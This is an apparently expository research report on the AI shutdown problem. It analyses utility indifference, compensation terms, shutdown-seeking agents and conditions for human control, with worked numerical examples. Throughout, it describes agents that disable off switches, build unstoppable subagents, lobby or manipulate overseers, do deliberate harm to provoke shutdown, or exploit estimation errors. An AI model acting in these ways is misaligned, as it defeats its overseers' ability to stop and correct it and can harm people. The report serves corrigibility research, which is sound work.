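# Shutdown indifference and corrigibility in learned agents with approximate objectives

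## What a shutdown guarantee promises, and what "approximate" means

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that does useful work and still lets people turn it off. It is part of the study of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept or assist correction, including shutdown, without resisting or manipulating its overseers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and treated shutdown as a crude form of correction that is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Researchers have since proposed many remedies, including interruptible learning rules, off-switch games and time-bounded objectives (*ShutdownMod*, 2026).

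A typical remedy for shutdown resistance comes with a theorem that an agent maximizing a certain objective will not interfere with its off switch. In practice, agents are neural networks trained on finite data, and nobody can say exactly what they maximize, or whether they maximize anything. How useful the theorem is for these agents depends on what it guarantees and which of its quantities are only approximately correct.

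### Agents, policies and values

An agent's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does. Most of the theory places the agent in a Markov decision process, a model of choice over time in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) builds one for shutdown from the usual parts: states, actions, the probability of each next state, a reward function that scores every step, a discount factor, and a distribution over starting states. Hudson also includes the agent's goal in the state, so that the model can represent a person changing that goal, and treats shutdown as one such change.

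The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If no single reward exceeds R, no value can exceed R/(1 − γ), a limit that *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) also uses. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An optimal policy has the highest possible value. In this report, saying that an agent "prefers" or "wants" something means only that the thing scores higher.

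### Why a reward maximizer may resist shutdown

Take an agent that earns 1 at every step, with γ at 0.9, so that continuing is worth 10. Shutdown is worth 0. A person will press the off button with probability 0.3 before the agent has earned anything. The agent can leave the button alone, or it can first disable it at a cost of 1. The two options come to:

- leaving the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
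- disabling the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The optimal policy disables the button, even though the reward function has no term for survival. Disabling it raises expected reward here whenever the action itself loses less than 3 in reward, because a 0.3 chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 3.

The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The loss of 1 can represent one step of delay, since 10 postponed by one step is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. With γ at 0.99, the same agent compares 70 with 99, so its incentive to go to the button is stronger. With γ below 0.7, the agent loses more from the delay than from the risk of shutdown, so it leaves the button alone.

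Soares and colleagues hold that almost any objective gives an agent this kind of reason to prevent its own shutdown, because the agent can usually achieve more of what it pursues by continuing to run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents whose preferences satisfy six assumptions. Such an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome with one.

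Thorstad doubts that the example shows what people take it to show. It treats the press as a random event that carries no information. A real request for shutdown is evidence that continuing would go badly, and an agent that gave weight to human wishes would revise its figure of 10 on hearing one. Thorstad is disputing an input to the calculation, not the arithmetic. The objection weakens the claim that every capable agent will resist shutdown, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose objective gives human wishes no weight. How often training produces such agents is an empirical question.

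### The five requirements

Forbidding resistance outright is harder than it seems. Hudson describes an agent in a small grid that must cross a tile to reach a target. Crossing the tile may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere in the grid disables such requests. Without any constraint or added reward, the agent's optimal policy is to walk straight to the target and refuse any request. If the designers forbid refusal, the best route is to detour to the button. If they reward acceptance instead, the best route is to loop back over the tile to provoke a request.

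Soares and colleagues drew up five requirements that exclude all three behaviours. An objective for a corrigible agent should:

1. give the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button;
2. give it no reason to prevent the press;
3. give it no reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press;
4. give it reason to build subagents and successors only if these also obey shutdown commands;
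5. otherwise have it pursue its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues knew of no objective that met all five requirements. The last requirement rules out an agent that does nothing, but it also creates a difficulty because the normal goal, as they describe it, is the programmers' first attempt at stating what they want, which may be flawed and is therefore untrusted. Thorstad drops the third requirement, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown.

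Proposals differ in the attitude to shutdown that they try to produce. An indifferent agent expects the same score whether or not the press comes, so it will not give up even 1 point to change the odds. Designers usually aim for this by compensating the agent for the reward it loses. A deferential agent takes the human's decision as information about what is worth doing, as in the off-switch game, where the agent is unsure of its own objective. A shutdown-seeking agent scores stopping above continuing. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports that, in a formal model where ceasing to exist counts as 0, an agent whose rewards all lie between −1 and 0 prefers to end. In the running example, a reward of −1 at every step makes continuing worth −10, so the agent gains from a press.

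Errors affect these attitudes differently. An indifferent agent must place equal value on the shutdown button being pressed and not being pressed, so a small error in either value gives it a slight reason to seek or avoid the press. A deferential agent relies on its beliefs about the human, and Everitt and colleagues note that it may ignore the command if it thinks the human is likely to choose badly. An agent that wants to be shut down can keep that preference despite some error, because it clearly values shutdown more than continuing, but the preference also gives it a reason to cause the button press.

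### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent can meet the requirements for corrigibility and still do harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that, in a one-step game, some corrigible policies leave the human with negative expected utility, and some policies that benefit the human are not corrigible. A guarantee of good outcomes therefore needs conditions beyond corrigibility.

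Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a set of conditions sufficient for a shutdown guarantee. In their model, the agent acts, the human requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent acts again. The human then receives some utility, where 0 is neutral. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it.

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down with probability 1.
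- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent proceed has lower expected utility than stopping it. Extra requests do no damage to the condition.
- Caution: the expected utility of shutting the agent down is at least 0, so that stopping it leaves the human no worse off than never having run it.

To prove that these protect the human, we can group the situations the human might face by what the human can observe. Where stopping is better, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the utility of stopping. Everywhere else, the human gets at least the utility that stopping would give. The human's average utility is therefore at least what it would be if the agent always stopped, which caution guarantees is at least 0.

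The chatbot example shows why the argument needs all three conditions. The chatbot could open a new window when told to stop, which violates obedience. It could steer the conversation so that the user never notices a reason to leave, which violates vigilance. Or it could make itself so indispensable that stopping it would do harm, in which case even a vigilant user would have no reason to ask it to stop.

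The conditions don't mention the agent's own objective, which makes them attractive for agents whose objectives are wrong. Suppose that in the running example the agent's objective always scores continuing at 10, but in three cases out of ten continuing would be worth −30 to the person, who presses the button in exactly those cases. If the agent stops on request, the person gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If it disables the button, the person gets 7 − 0.3 × 30 − 1 = −3 on average, while the agent's objective still scores the outcome at 9.

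The conditions are also demanding because they hold with certainty or not at all. How much disobedience a person can tolerate depends on the worst outcome a request might have prevented. An agent that ignores a fraction q of requests leaves the person with 7 − 9q, which stays positive until q reaches about 0.78. With −3,000 in place of −30, the figure becomes 7 − 900q, which turns negative once the agent ignores more than about one request in 130.

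Carey and Everitt also define a weaker obedience "on distribution", under which the agent only has to obey requests that arise. An agent that would refuse some unusual request passes this test as long as nobody makes that request. They require the stronger version for human control, because people may change their minds and start making requests they never made before.

Their conditions describe what the agent and the human do, whereas Soares and colleagues describe what an objective gives an agent reason to do. This difference matters considerably for a trained agent, because a theorem about incentives predicts the agent's behaviour only to the extent that its policy follows those incentives. People can test a condition on behaviour directly, though never in every situation. Vigilance is still hard to check because its definition refers to the human's true utility.

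### Three gaps

"Approximate" can refer to a gap at any of three points between what people want and what an agent does.

The specification gap is the difference between the objective designers intend and the one they write down. Hudson's example is training on user approval, which made language models flatter their users. Everitt and colleagues mention a boat-racing agent that drove in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning, because of a subtle mistake in its reward function. In the running example, the objective that scores continuing at 10 has this gap, because the person would score it at −30.

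The learning gap is the difference between the specified objective and the reward or value estimate the agent learns from data. Even if the designers specify the objective correctly, the network may estimate the value of continuing at 12 when it should be 10. Everitt and colleagues point out that a learned reward function cannot be better than its training data, and that data collected before deployment may not describe situations the agent reaches much later.

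The control gap is the difference between the best policy for that estimate and the policy that training produces. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, distinguishes prediction, which estimates how much reward a fixed policy will earn, from control, which searches for the policy that earns the most. Rawat also warns that reinforcement learning can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that it has done so. This gap can make an agent look safer than it is. If the agent never discovers the disabling action during training, it leaves the button alone and earns 7 instead of 9, but further training may lead it to disable the button.

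Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) observe in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that learning a reward function and optimizing for it usually happen in separate stages. An agent that does both at once may steer the learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, and the learning gap then depends partly on the agent's choices.

The formal results repeatedly use two measures. Objective error is the difference between the objective an agent should have and the one it has, so it includes errors from both specification and learning. Control error is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a given objective.

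### Worst-case and average error

A bound on error also needs a rule for combining errors across states. The worst-case error is the largest error in any state. The average error weights each state by how often it occurs, usually in the training data.

Worst-case bounds are easier to build on. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) contains a general version of an older result: if a value estimate is within ε of the optimal value in every state, an agent that always takes the action that looks best under that estimate loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the optimal policy. The estimate may be ε too high for the action the agent picks and ε too low for the one it should have picked. A single choice can therefore lose up to 2γε, with the factor γ because the estimate applies to the next state. The agent may make the same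 error at every later step, so the discounted losses can add up to 2γε/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9, the multiplier is 18, so an agent whose estimates have an error of 0.1 can lose at most 1.8. The agent in the running example would lose 2 by leaving the button alone, so it disables the button despite its imperfect estimates. With an error of 0.2, the bound rises to 3.6, which is more than 2, so it no longer determines whether the agent disables the button. Similarly, good behaviour is guaranteed only if the agent would lose more than the bound by choosing another action. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 198, so far-sighted agents need much more accurate estimates.

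Training, however, usually reduces an average error. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 training situations involve the off button, and that a network's value estimate is off by 5 in those 10 and exact in the rest. Its average error is 0.005 and its mean-squared error, the average of the squared errors, is 0.025. Both are small, but the worst-case error is 5. In general, a mean-squared error of m permits an error as large as √(m/p) in a situation that makes up a fraction p of the data. If the situation never occurs in the data, the average places no limit on the error there. Thorstad, despite his doubts about shutdown resistance, accepts that giving agents ample experience of shutdown requests in training could improve safety.

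Averages can still support a weaker guarantee. *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation* (2010) distinguishes a policy's robust loss, which is its worst case, from its expected loss, which depends on where the agent is likely to start. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* measures errors over one distribution of states and bounds the loss over another. Such results help only when the data resemble the situations in which the agent will act, but shutdown requests tend to come when something unusual has happened.

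Average error and worst-case error are easy to confuse, even in careful work. Nayebi's abstract describes an agent that learns each of its objectives to a given mean-squared error, but his theorems make the stronger assumption that the learned objective stays within a fixed distance of the true one on every possible history.

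## Compensating an agent for being shut down

The agent in the running example disables its off switch because it would lose 10 points if someone pressed the switch. One remedy is to give the agent 10 points whenever someone presses the switch, so that it loses nothing overall. Researchers call this utility indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, describes it as the first technical proposal for solving the shutdown problem.

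### The compensating term

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The detonator gives little protection by itself, because a very capable AI would take control of the explosives or the person. An AI indifferent to being destroyed would have no reason to do either.

Utility indifference changes the agent's scores and leaves its beliefs alone. Designers might try to get the same effect by making the agent believe that the shutdown button can never be pressed. The early forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argues that such an agent still prefers the world without a press, and that it may work out that someone has tampered with its beliefs and try to change them back.

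In Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, the same idea serves agents that learn their values from people and would otherwise have reason to manipulate what they learn. Soares and colleagues adapted it to the off button. In their model the agent takes an action a, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. The designers supply a normal utility N and a shutdown utility S, which rewards stopping. The agent maximizes a combination of the two:

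- without a press, U = N
- after a press, U = S + f(a), where f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

The first part of f is a bonus that replaces what the agent would have earned if the button had not been pressed. The second part subtracts what it expects to earn by shutting down. By the time the agent chooses its second action, f is fixed, so it doesn't affect that choice. An agent that sees the button pressed therefore stops, because S rewards stopping.

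To see what happens before the press, write n(a) and s(a) for the two expectations and p(a) for the probability of a press after action a. Then

E[U | a] = (1 − p(a)) × n(a) + p(a) × [s(a) + n(a) − s(a)] = n(a)

The probability of a press no longer affects the agent's score. In the running example, leaving the button alone now scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, and disabling it scores 9. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any normal utility, however little, to change the odds of a press.

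The forum post *Indifference and compensatory rewards* defines the compensatory reward more generally as the value the agent assigns to its situation before a change minus the value it assigns afterwards. For some learning rules, this difference is already zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) distinguishes three goals for such methods. The first is to make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence it. The second, called effective disbelief, is to make the agent act as though an event could never happen. The third is to switch the agent from one reward function to another without the agent acting in anticipation of the switch. The formula above produces effective disbelief, because an agent that maximizes n(a) behaves exactly like a normal agent that is certain nobody will press the button.

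Armstrong and O'Rourke also claim that these methods work even when people don't otherwise fully understand what the agent's reward implies. This is an advantage for agents with approximate objectives. In the earlier case, where the agent scores continuing at 10 but the person would score it at −30, compensation of 10 still makes the agent indifferent, because it only has to match the agent's own score. The specification gap therefore doesn't affect indifference, although it is still the reason for wanting a button.

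### What goes wrong when the term is exact

An agent that acts as though nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could write software that halts the machinery after a press, but this takes slightly more effort. Suppose the extra effort lowers n from 10 to 9.99, while machinery that can't be stopped lowers s from 0 to −1,000. The agent still writes the unstoppable version. After a press it would lose 1,000 under S, but f would rise by the same amount, so its total would be 10, compared with 9.99 for the version that can be stopped.

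The same reasoning applies when the agent builds a successor or rewrites its own code, so the formula fails the requirement that successors obey shutdown commands. Arbital reports the corresponding objection to Armstrong's 2010 proposal and credits the objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. The compensation subtracts the shutdown utility, so any loss the agent causes in that utility is offset by an equal increase in compensation.

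Effective disbelief also gives the agent an incentive to have its button pressed after bad luck. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so n would be 10, and the agent would receive 10 as compensation after tails. Because it would get 10 either way, it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after any disappointment, so that people would press the button for it.

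*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) changes when the agent calculates the compensation. The agent calculates it when the press happens, as the value of continuing normally from that exact state minus the value of pursuing the shutdown goal from there. In the coin example, the state after tails already includes the bad luck, so the compensation is 0 and the arm gains nothing.

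Holtman also attributes part of the trouble with successors to the earlier model, which placed the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing could alter it. In Holtman's model the reward function is part of the world, and the agent has reason to protect the shutdown part of it as long as a button press has some chance of happening. In one simulation, however, a visitor offered the agent extra production if it would delete its compensation term. The agent refused a bribe worth 4 cars and accepted one worth 6. With a penalty of 10,000 for altering the reward function, the bribe had to be worth about 5,000 cars.

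These simulations take place in a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 before people press a button and −2 afterwards, and each electric car earns 1 throughout. They press it at the end of the sixth step unless the agent gives up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power. With Holtman's term, it didn't lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power shown.

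The compensated agent still neglected what it would need after the button press. It would not give up one car to stop a process that would later disable electric production. It was indifferent between building a second assembly line that could be stopped and one that couldn't. In another run, it interrupted production at the sixth step to improve a petrol line that it would never use.

To correct the neglect, Holtman adds a large penalty for any state in which an agent with the shutdown goal could no longer reach a minimum score. The penalty makes the agent preserve electric production and build the stoppable line. It has no effect on a line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. Holtman expects that advanced agents would usually prefer subagents they can stop and redirect, but this is not part of the proof.

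### Routing around the button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a naive version of compensation, equal to the reward the agent expects to receive once it has reached a state where the button works. Its designers have hard-coded the agent to obey shutdown commands in such states. There is a 10% chance that the agent's reward function has a sign error, and in half of those cases the person would lose 50 by letting it run.

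Carey's agent can pass through the button state or take a route around it. If the detour gives the agent slightly less reward, it passes through, the person can stop it when it is faulty, and the game is worth 0.9 to the person on average. If the detour gives slightly more reward, the agent takes it, because the compensation makes up for a button press but not for passing up the chance to avoid the button. The game's average value to the person then cannot exceed zero, whatever instructions they give. Carey considers a small gain from the detour just as realistic as a small loss, since the agent might find another use for the button's hardware.

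Setting the payment equal to what the agent would earn by avoiding shutdown closes this loophole, but then the options tie and the theory no longer determines which one the agent takes. Designers could have the agent defer to the person whenever options tie, but Carey points out that it would then defer in every state where it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

### Conditions for a guarantee

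Carey and Everitt work out what else has to hold before indifference leads to good shutdown behaviour. Their Proposition 16 concerns the agent's first action, before the person decides whether to request shutdown, and its later response. It has four conditions:

1. Whenever the agent's first action is the best one for its normal objective given no request, the person remains vigilant.
2. After any such first action, the agent is still able to obey every request that may arise.
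3. Under every policy, both a request and the absence of one have some probability.
4. Caution holds under every policy.

If these conditions hold and the shutdown utility includes a large enough penalty k for failing to stop, then the person is vigilant, caution holds, and the resulting agent obeys on distribution, which is the weaker form of obedience.

The conditions already assume much of what people want from a shutdown guarantee. An indifferent agent has no motive to mislead the person about shutdown, but it may mislead them for other reasons, and the first condition assumes that it doesn't. The second condition excludes the unstoppable machinery, and the third excludes actions that make requests impossible, such as disabling the button completely.

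The penalty is also a problem for trained policies. The proof chooses k to be more than twice the largest normal score divided by the probability that a disobedient policy disobeys. In the running example, where the largest score is 10, k must be above 67 for a policy that ignores every request, and above about 67,000 for one that ignores one request in a thousand. Carey and Everitt consider a finite set of deterministic policies, so some k is large enough for all of them. If a network's probability of disobeying can be arbitrarily small, this method gives no single k that works for every policy.

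### How much error the agent tolerates

Soares and colleagues remark in a footnote that compensation close to the correct amount may be enough if manipulation would lose the agent a lot of utility, and that it has to be closer when manipulation would lose the agent less. The arithmetic below, which does not come from any of the papers, quantifies this for the running example.

Suppose the compensation is 10 + e when it should be 10. The agent can disable the button or press it itself, and either move costs 1. Its options score as follows:

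- leaving the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 + e) = 10 + 0.3e
- disabling the button: 10 − 1 = 9
- pressing the button: 10 + e − 1 = 9 + e

The agent disables the button when 10 + 0.3e is less than 9, which happens when e is below about −3.3. It presses the button itself when 9 + e exceeds 10 + 0.3e, which happens when e is above about 1.4. Between these limits, it leaves the button alone. In general, if tampering lowers the agent's utility by c and the probability of a press is p, the limits are −c/p and c/(1 − p).

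| Probability of a press | Cost of tampering | Agent disables the button if e is below | Agent presses the button if e is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | −3.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | −0.033 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −100 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.0101 |

When the button is unlikely to be pressed, the agent expects to lose little by leaving it alone even if the compensation is too low, so it tolerates large negative errors. Positive errors must be much smaller, because the agent can press the button itself and make an unlikely gain certain. The largest positive error it tolerates is barely more than the utility it gives up to press the button.

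The table also shows why exact compensation gives so little security. At e = 0 the agent has no incentive to tamper, but its only reason not to is the reward it would lose by doing so. In Holtman's simulations, the agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced production in that step by 1%, and was indifferent between tampering and carrying on when production stayed the same. When production rose by 1%, the agent pressed or disabled the button.

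Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to interfere with. In one design, the agent runs normally only while it receives signed permission messages from an operations centre, and it treats their absence as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, which raises c for disabling in the table. The design does less to stop the agent from causing a press, since an agent that wants to be stopped may only need to block the messages.

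Holtman's factory also shows the effect of slightly wrong compensation. Before introducing the compensation term, Holtman tried adjusting the reward for electric cars made after the button press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5, for an earlier one when it was 2.5, and not at all when it was 2.0. Holtman later gave another agent 90% of the calculated compensation so that it would give some weight to what happened after the press. As he had hoped, it built a subagent that it could stop, but it also spent two steps lobbying to delay the press. In the running example, 90% compensation means an e of −1, which is enough to make the agent disable the button if it loses less than 0.3 by doing so.

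### Where the error comes from

An inaccurate value estimate doesn't necessarily produce an error in the compensation. If a network estimates the value of continuing at 12 when the true value is 10, and the agent uses 12 in both branches of the formula, the agent is still indifferent, because e is the difference between the payment and the value the agent itself expects from continuing. Holtman similarly notes that the proofs still apply to agents that learn how the world works if the learned model is sufficiently consistent with itself at each moment.

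It is hard to keep the compensation matched to the value the agent expects from continuing when the two are computed separately. If designers fix the compensation in advance, it becomes too small as soon as the agent's prospects improve. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that wins the lottery after its designers have balanced the value of shutdown against the value of continuing, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. If a separate network learns the compensation, it will make errors of its own. Holtman's version needs the value of continuing from the state in which someone pressed the button, but an agent that stops there never finds out what continuing would have brought.

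The average training error also does not reveal how large the errors are in these situations. The network in the earlier training example was off by 5 whenever the button was involved. If that error is in the payment, the agent disables the button when the error is negative and presses the button when the error is positive, even at a tampering cost of 1.

A longer horizon makes the required accuracy harder to reach. With γ at 0.99, continuing is worth 100, and one step of delay still loses 1. The limits stay at −3.3 and 1.4, but 1.4 is now only 1.4% of the value that the compensation has to match, down from 14%.

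### Why search finds the errors

So far e has been the same for every action. In practice the agent may misjudge the compensation differently for each way of influencing the button. If the error after action a is e(a), the agent's score for that action becomes

(1 − p(a)) × n(a) + p(a) × [n(a) + e(a)] = n(a) + p(a) × e(a)

The agent therefore gains by choosing actions that make a press of the shutdown button likely where the payment is too high and unlikely where it is too low. It doesn't need to detect the errors in the payment to do this, because actions with favourable errors score higher.

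Suppose the agent has many ways to bring about a button press, each costing 1, and the compensation is exact if it leaves the button alone. For the other actions, the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Each of these actions beats leaving the button alone only if its error exceeds 1, which has a probability of about 2.3%. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one exceeds 1 is about 21% with 10 actions and 90% with 100. The estimates are no less accurate with 100 actions than with one, but the agent takes the action with the highest score, and a high-scoring action is more likely to have a favourable error.

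Errors in a real network would not be independent. Similar actions would share similar errors, so a hundred variations on one plan might give only a few independent chances for error. But a wider search also tends to find ways of tampering that sacrifice less utility, which narrows the limits in the table. If the agent underestimates the compensation for leaving the button alone, finding one way to disable it at little loss of utility is enough to make tampering look better.

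Holtman warns of the same effect in planning generally. An agent with an imperfect model of the world has an incentive to exploit prediction noise in the model's weak parts, unless it discounts outcomes it is unsure about. But this discount can interfere with compensation, because the value of continuing after a press is probably among the agent's least certain estimates. If the agent discounts that value more heavily than the value of continuing without a press, e becomes negative and the agent gains a reason to disable the button.

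An agent may also create a new error. Holtman's compensation subtracts the value that a pure shutdown agent, one with only the shutdown reward function, could obtain from the same state. The compensated agent can gain reward by building a device that checks the agent's reward function and sabotages electric-car production if it finds the pure shutdown function. The device never goes off because the real agent has the combined function, but it lowers the subtracted value and so raises the payment for a button press. In a simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman discovered this problem after failing to prove corrigibility without assuming that the world responds identically to all three reward functions, and designed a more complex correction term to prevent it.

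## Agents that want to be shut down

An agent that receives slightly too little compensation for being shut down has a reason to disable its shutdown button. Designers could avoid this by deliberately overcompensating the agent. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) goes further and proposes agents whose only final goal is to be shut down.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that shuts down at the first opportunity as fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson get work out of such an agent by putting obstacles between it and its off switch. People remove the obstacles once the agent has completed its tasks, so shutdown is its incentive to work.

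The obstacles to shutdown also serve as a tripwire. Designers who worry that the agent might learn to hack can keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer to open the safe in exchange for work. An agent that can't break the lock does the work, while one that can break it presses the button and shuts down before using the skill on anything else. Designers could similarly guard against unwanted internet access by putting the shutdown procedure on a website.

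Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea with two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). The inner one is weak enough that any AI close to a dangerous ability could break out and reach the shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. Conitzer also gives the agent a secondary goal, such as being helpful, to pursue when it can't shut down.

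### Why shutdown might be an easy goal

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as compute use falling below a threshold, or train the agent by giving it a large reward each time it presses a shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson expect the precise weighting required for indifference to be considerably harder to train.

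In the running example, rewards are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, so no future is worth more than 10. A shutdown score above 10 therefore makes stopping better than any possible future. Designers can fix the score at 12, whereas they would have to adjust compensation whenever the agent's prospects change.

Shutdown also gives the agent less reason to keep making sure that it has succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson describe an agent whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it may be 99.999% certain of success, but more paperclips and checks still raise the probability a little, so it keeps using resources. A successful shutdown ends this process.

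The agent may still take precautions before trying to shut down. It might fear that a failed attempt would leave it no later chance, and so disempower people first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block an agent that tried this, so a simple attempt at shutdown would be more reliable. This reply is convincing when the shutdown button is within reach, but weaker when obstacles prevent shutdown because, as Conitzer points out, an agent that can't yet shut down may gather power in order to do so.

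### The incentive to provoke a shutdown

Suppose that the agent in the running example scores shutdown at 12 and continuing at 10. It still earns its ordinary reward, so it resembles Conitzer's version more than Goldstein and Robinson's. A person will press the button with probability 0.3, and tampering costs 1:

- leaving the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6
- disabling the button: 10 − 1 = 9
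- pressing the button: 12 − 1 = 11

The agent presses the button, or, if designers put it out of reach, can still influence the person who controls it. Soares and colleagues prove that, if shutdown scores high enough, the agent will give up normal utility to make a press more likely. They warn that it might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to press. In the example, raising the probability of a press from 0.3 to 1 is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to the agent, however much this harms people.

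The ability to switch an agent off usually discourages threats, since shutdown deprives the agent of whatever it hoped to gain. But switching off a shutdown-seeking agent gives it what it wants. The outcome can therefore be bad even if the person is perfectly vigilant and the agent perfectly obedient. If the agent does damage worth 50 to get the person to press the shutdown button, pressing it leaves the person 50 worse off than if the agent had never run, which violates caution.

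### Slow shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson accept that these agents may manipulate people, but treat this as a problem of building the right obstacles. Because the agent's failures end in shutdown, designers can learn from them and try again. In their example, an agent that should produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. In the next version, the designers could respond to such behaviour with a slow shutdown, which reduces the agent's computing power until it can barely act but doesn't quite stop it. Misbehaving would then be a less effective way to get shut down than doing the work.

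An agent might receive a reward of 12 on shutdown and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step. If its task takes ten steps, finishing the task is worth 12 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 4.2. If misbehaving brings shutdown after one step with probability 0.8, misbehaving is worth 0.8 × 12 × 0.9, or about 8.6. At that probability, finishing the task is worth more only if shutdown after misbehaviour takes at least 8 steps, or at least 98 steps for a 100-step task. Changing the size of the reward doesn't affect these thresholds, because the agent receives the same reward by either route.

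A delay nearly as long as the task is only a minor inconvenience to people if the slowed agent is harmless. But the agent could arrange for some damage to continue until it is completely off, which would give people good reason to stop it at once. The method also requires the agent to distinguish barely running from being shut down. If the designers define shutdown as using less than a certain amount of computing power, and the agent learns a slightly higher threshold, it may count the slow shutdown as success.

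Developers can easily try again after an agent produces a disturbing picture, but not after it causes serious harm. Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may be impossible to build effective obstacles for superintelligent agents, though they doubt that anyone could easily show this. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test the development process and then giving deployed agents other goals. The deployed agents would have no motive to manipulate their users into turning them off, but they would lack the tripwire.

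### How much error the preference tolerates

The margin is how far shutdown scores above continuing. The table shows the effect of widening it in the running example. An error of −1 means the agent scores shutdown 1 too low.

| Intended score for shutdown | Agent disables the button if the error is below (tampering costs 1) | Agent disables the button if the error is below (tampering costs 0.01) | Most the agent gives up to make a press certain | Agent tries to reach a locked button if its chance of success is above |
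|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (indifferent) | −3.3 | −0.03 | 0 | never tries |
| 12 | −5.3 | −2.03 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 30 | −23.3 | −20.03 | 14 | 5% |

An agent that scores shutdown at 12 tolerates an error of about 2 even when tampering takes little effort, because it still has no incentive to prevent someone from pressing the shutdown button.

The last two columns show the downside of this protection. The final one assumes that nobody else will press the button and that each attempt to reach it lowers the agent's utility by 1, so an attempt is worthwhile when the margin times the chance of success exceeds 1. Conitzer thinks a straightforward version built on a current language model might spend all its time trying to shut itself down, but expects that designers can make an agent give up after a short while. A narrow margin makes this easier but reduces the tolerance for error.

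Even if an agent learns a preference for shutdown perfectly, that preference is wrong while people still want work done. If the agent's work is worth 10 to a person and the agent presses its shutdown button before starting, the person loses all 10. Training that teaches the preference more accurately makes this outcome more likely.

### When the goal is learned

During training, pressing the shutdown button, halting the process, ending the episode and receiving the reward can all happen together. A network could learn to value any of them, and researchers could not tell which from its training scores.

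Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an agent that learns to value pressing the button instead of shutting down. This agent has an incentive to disconnect the button so that it can keep running after pressing it. In the running example, pressing a working button gives the agent 12 once, while pressing a disconnected one gives it 12 at every step, which is worth 120. The margin of 2 offers no protection because the agent has attached the correct value for shutting down to pressing the button.

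Conitzer notes that an agent rewarded for the halt itself might find another way to stop running, such as blowing up the world, and suggests giving it the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. To learn that goal, a network would need training cases in which the button fails or the process stops for another reason.

The agent also has to learn what counts as itself and what counts as being off. Goldstein and Robinson mention an agent that tries to maximize the number of times it shuts down, which would give it a reason to want to be restarted. An agent that identifies with all its copies might try to destroy the world so that none survives. Another might regard splitting into two new agents as a kind of death. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. Halting the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling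 the work could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

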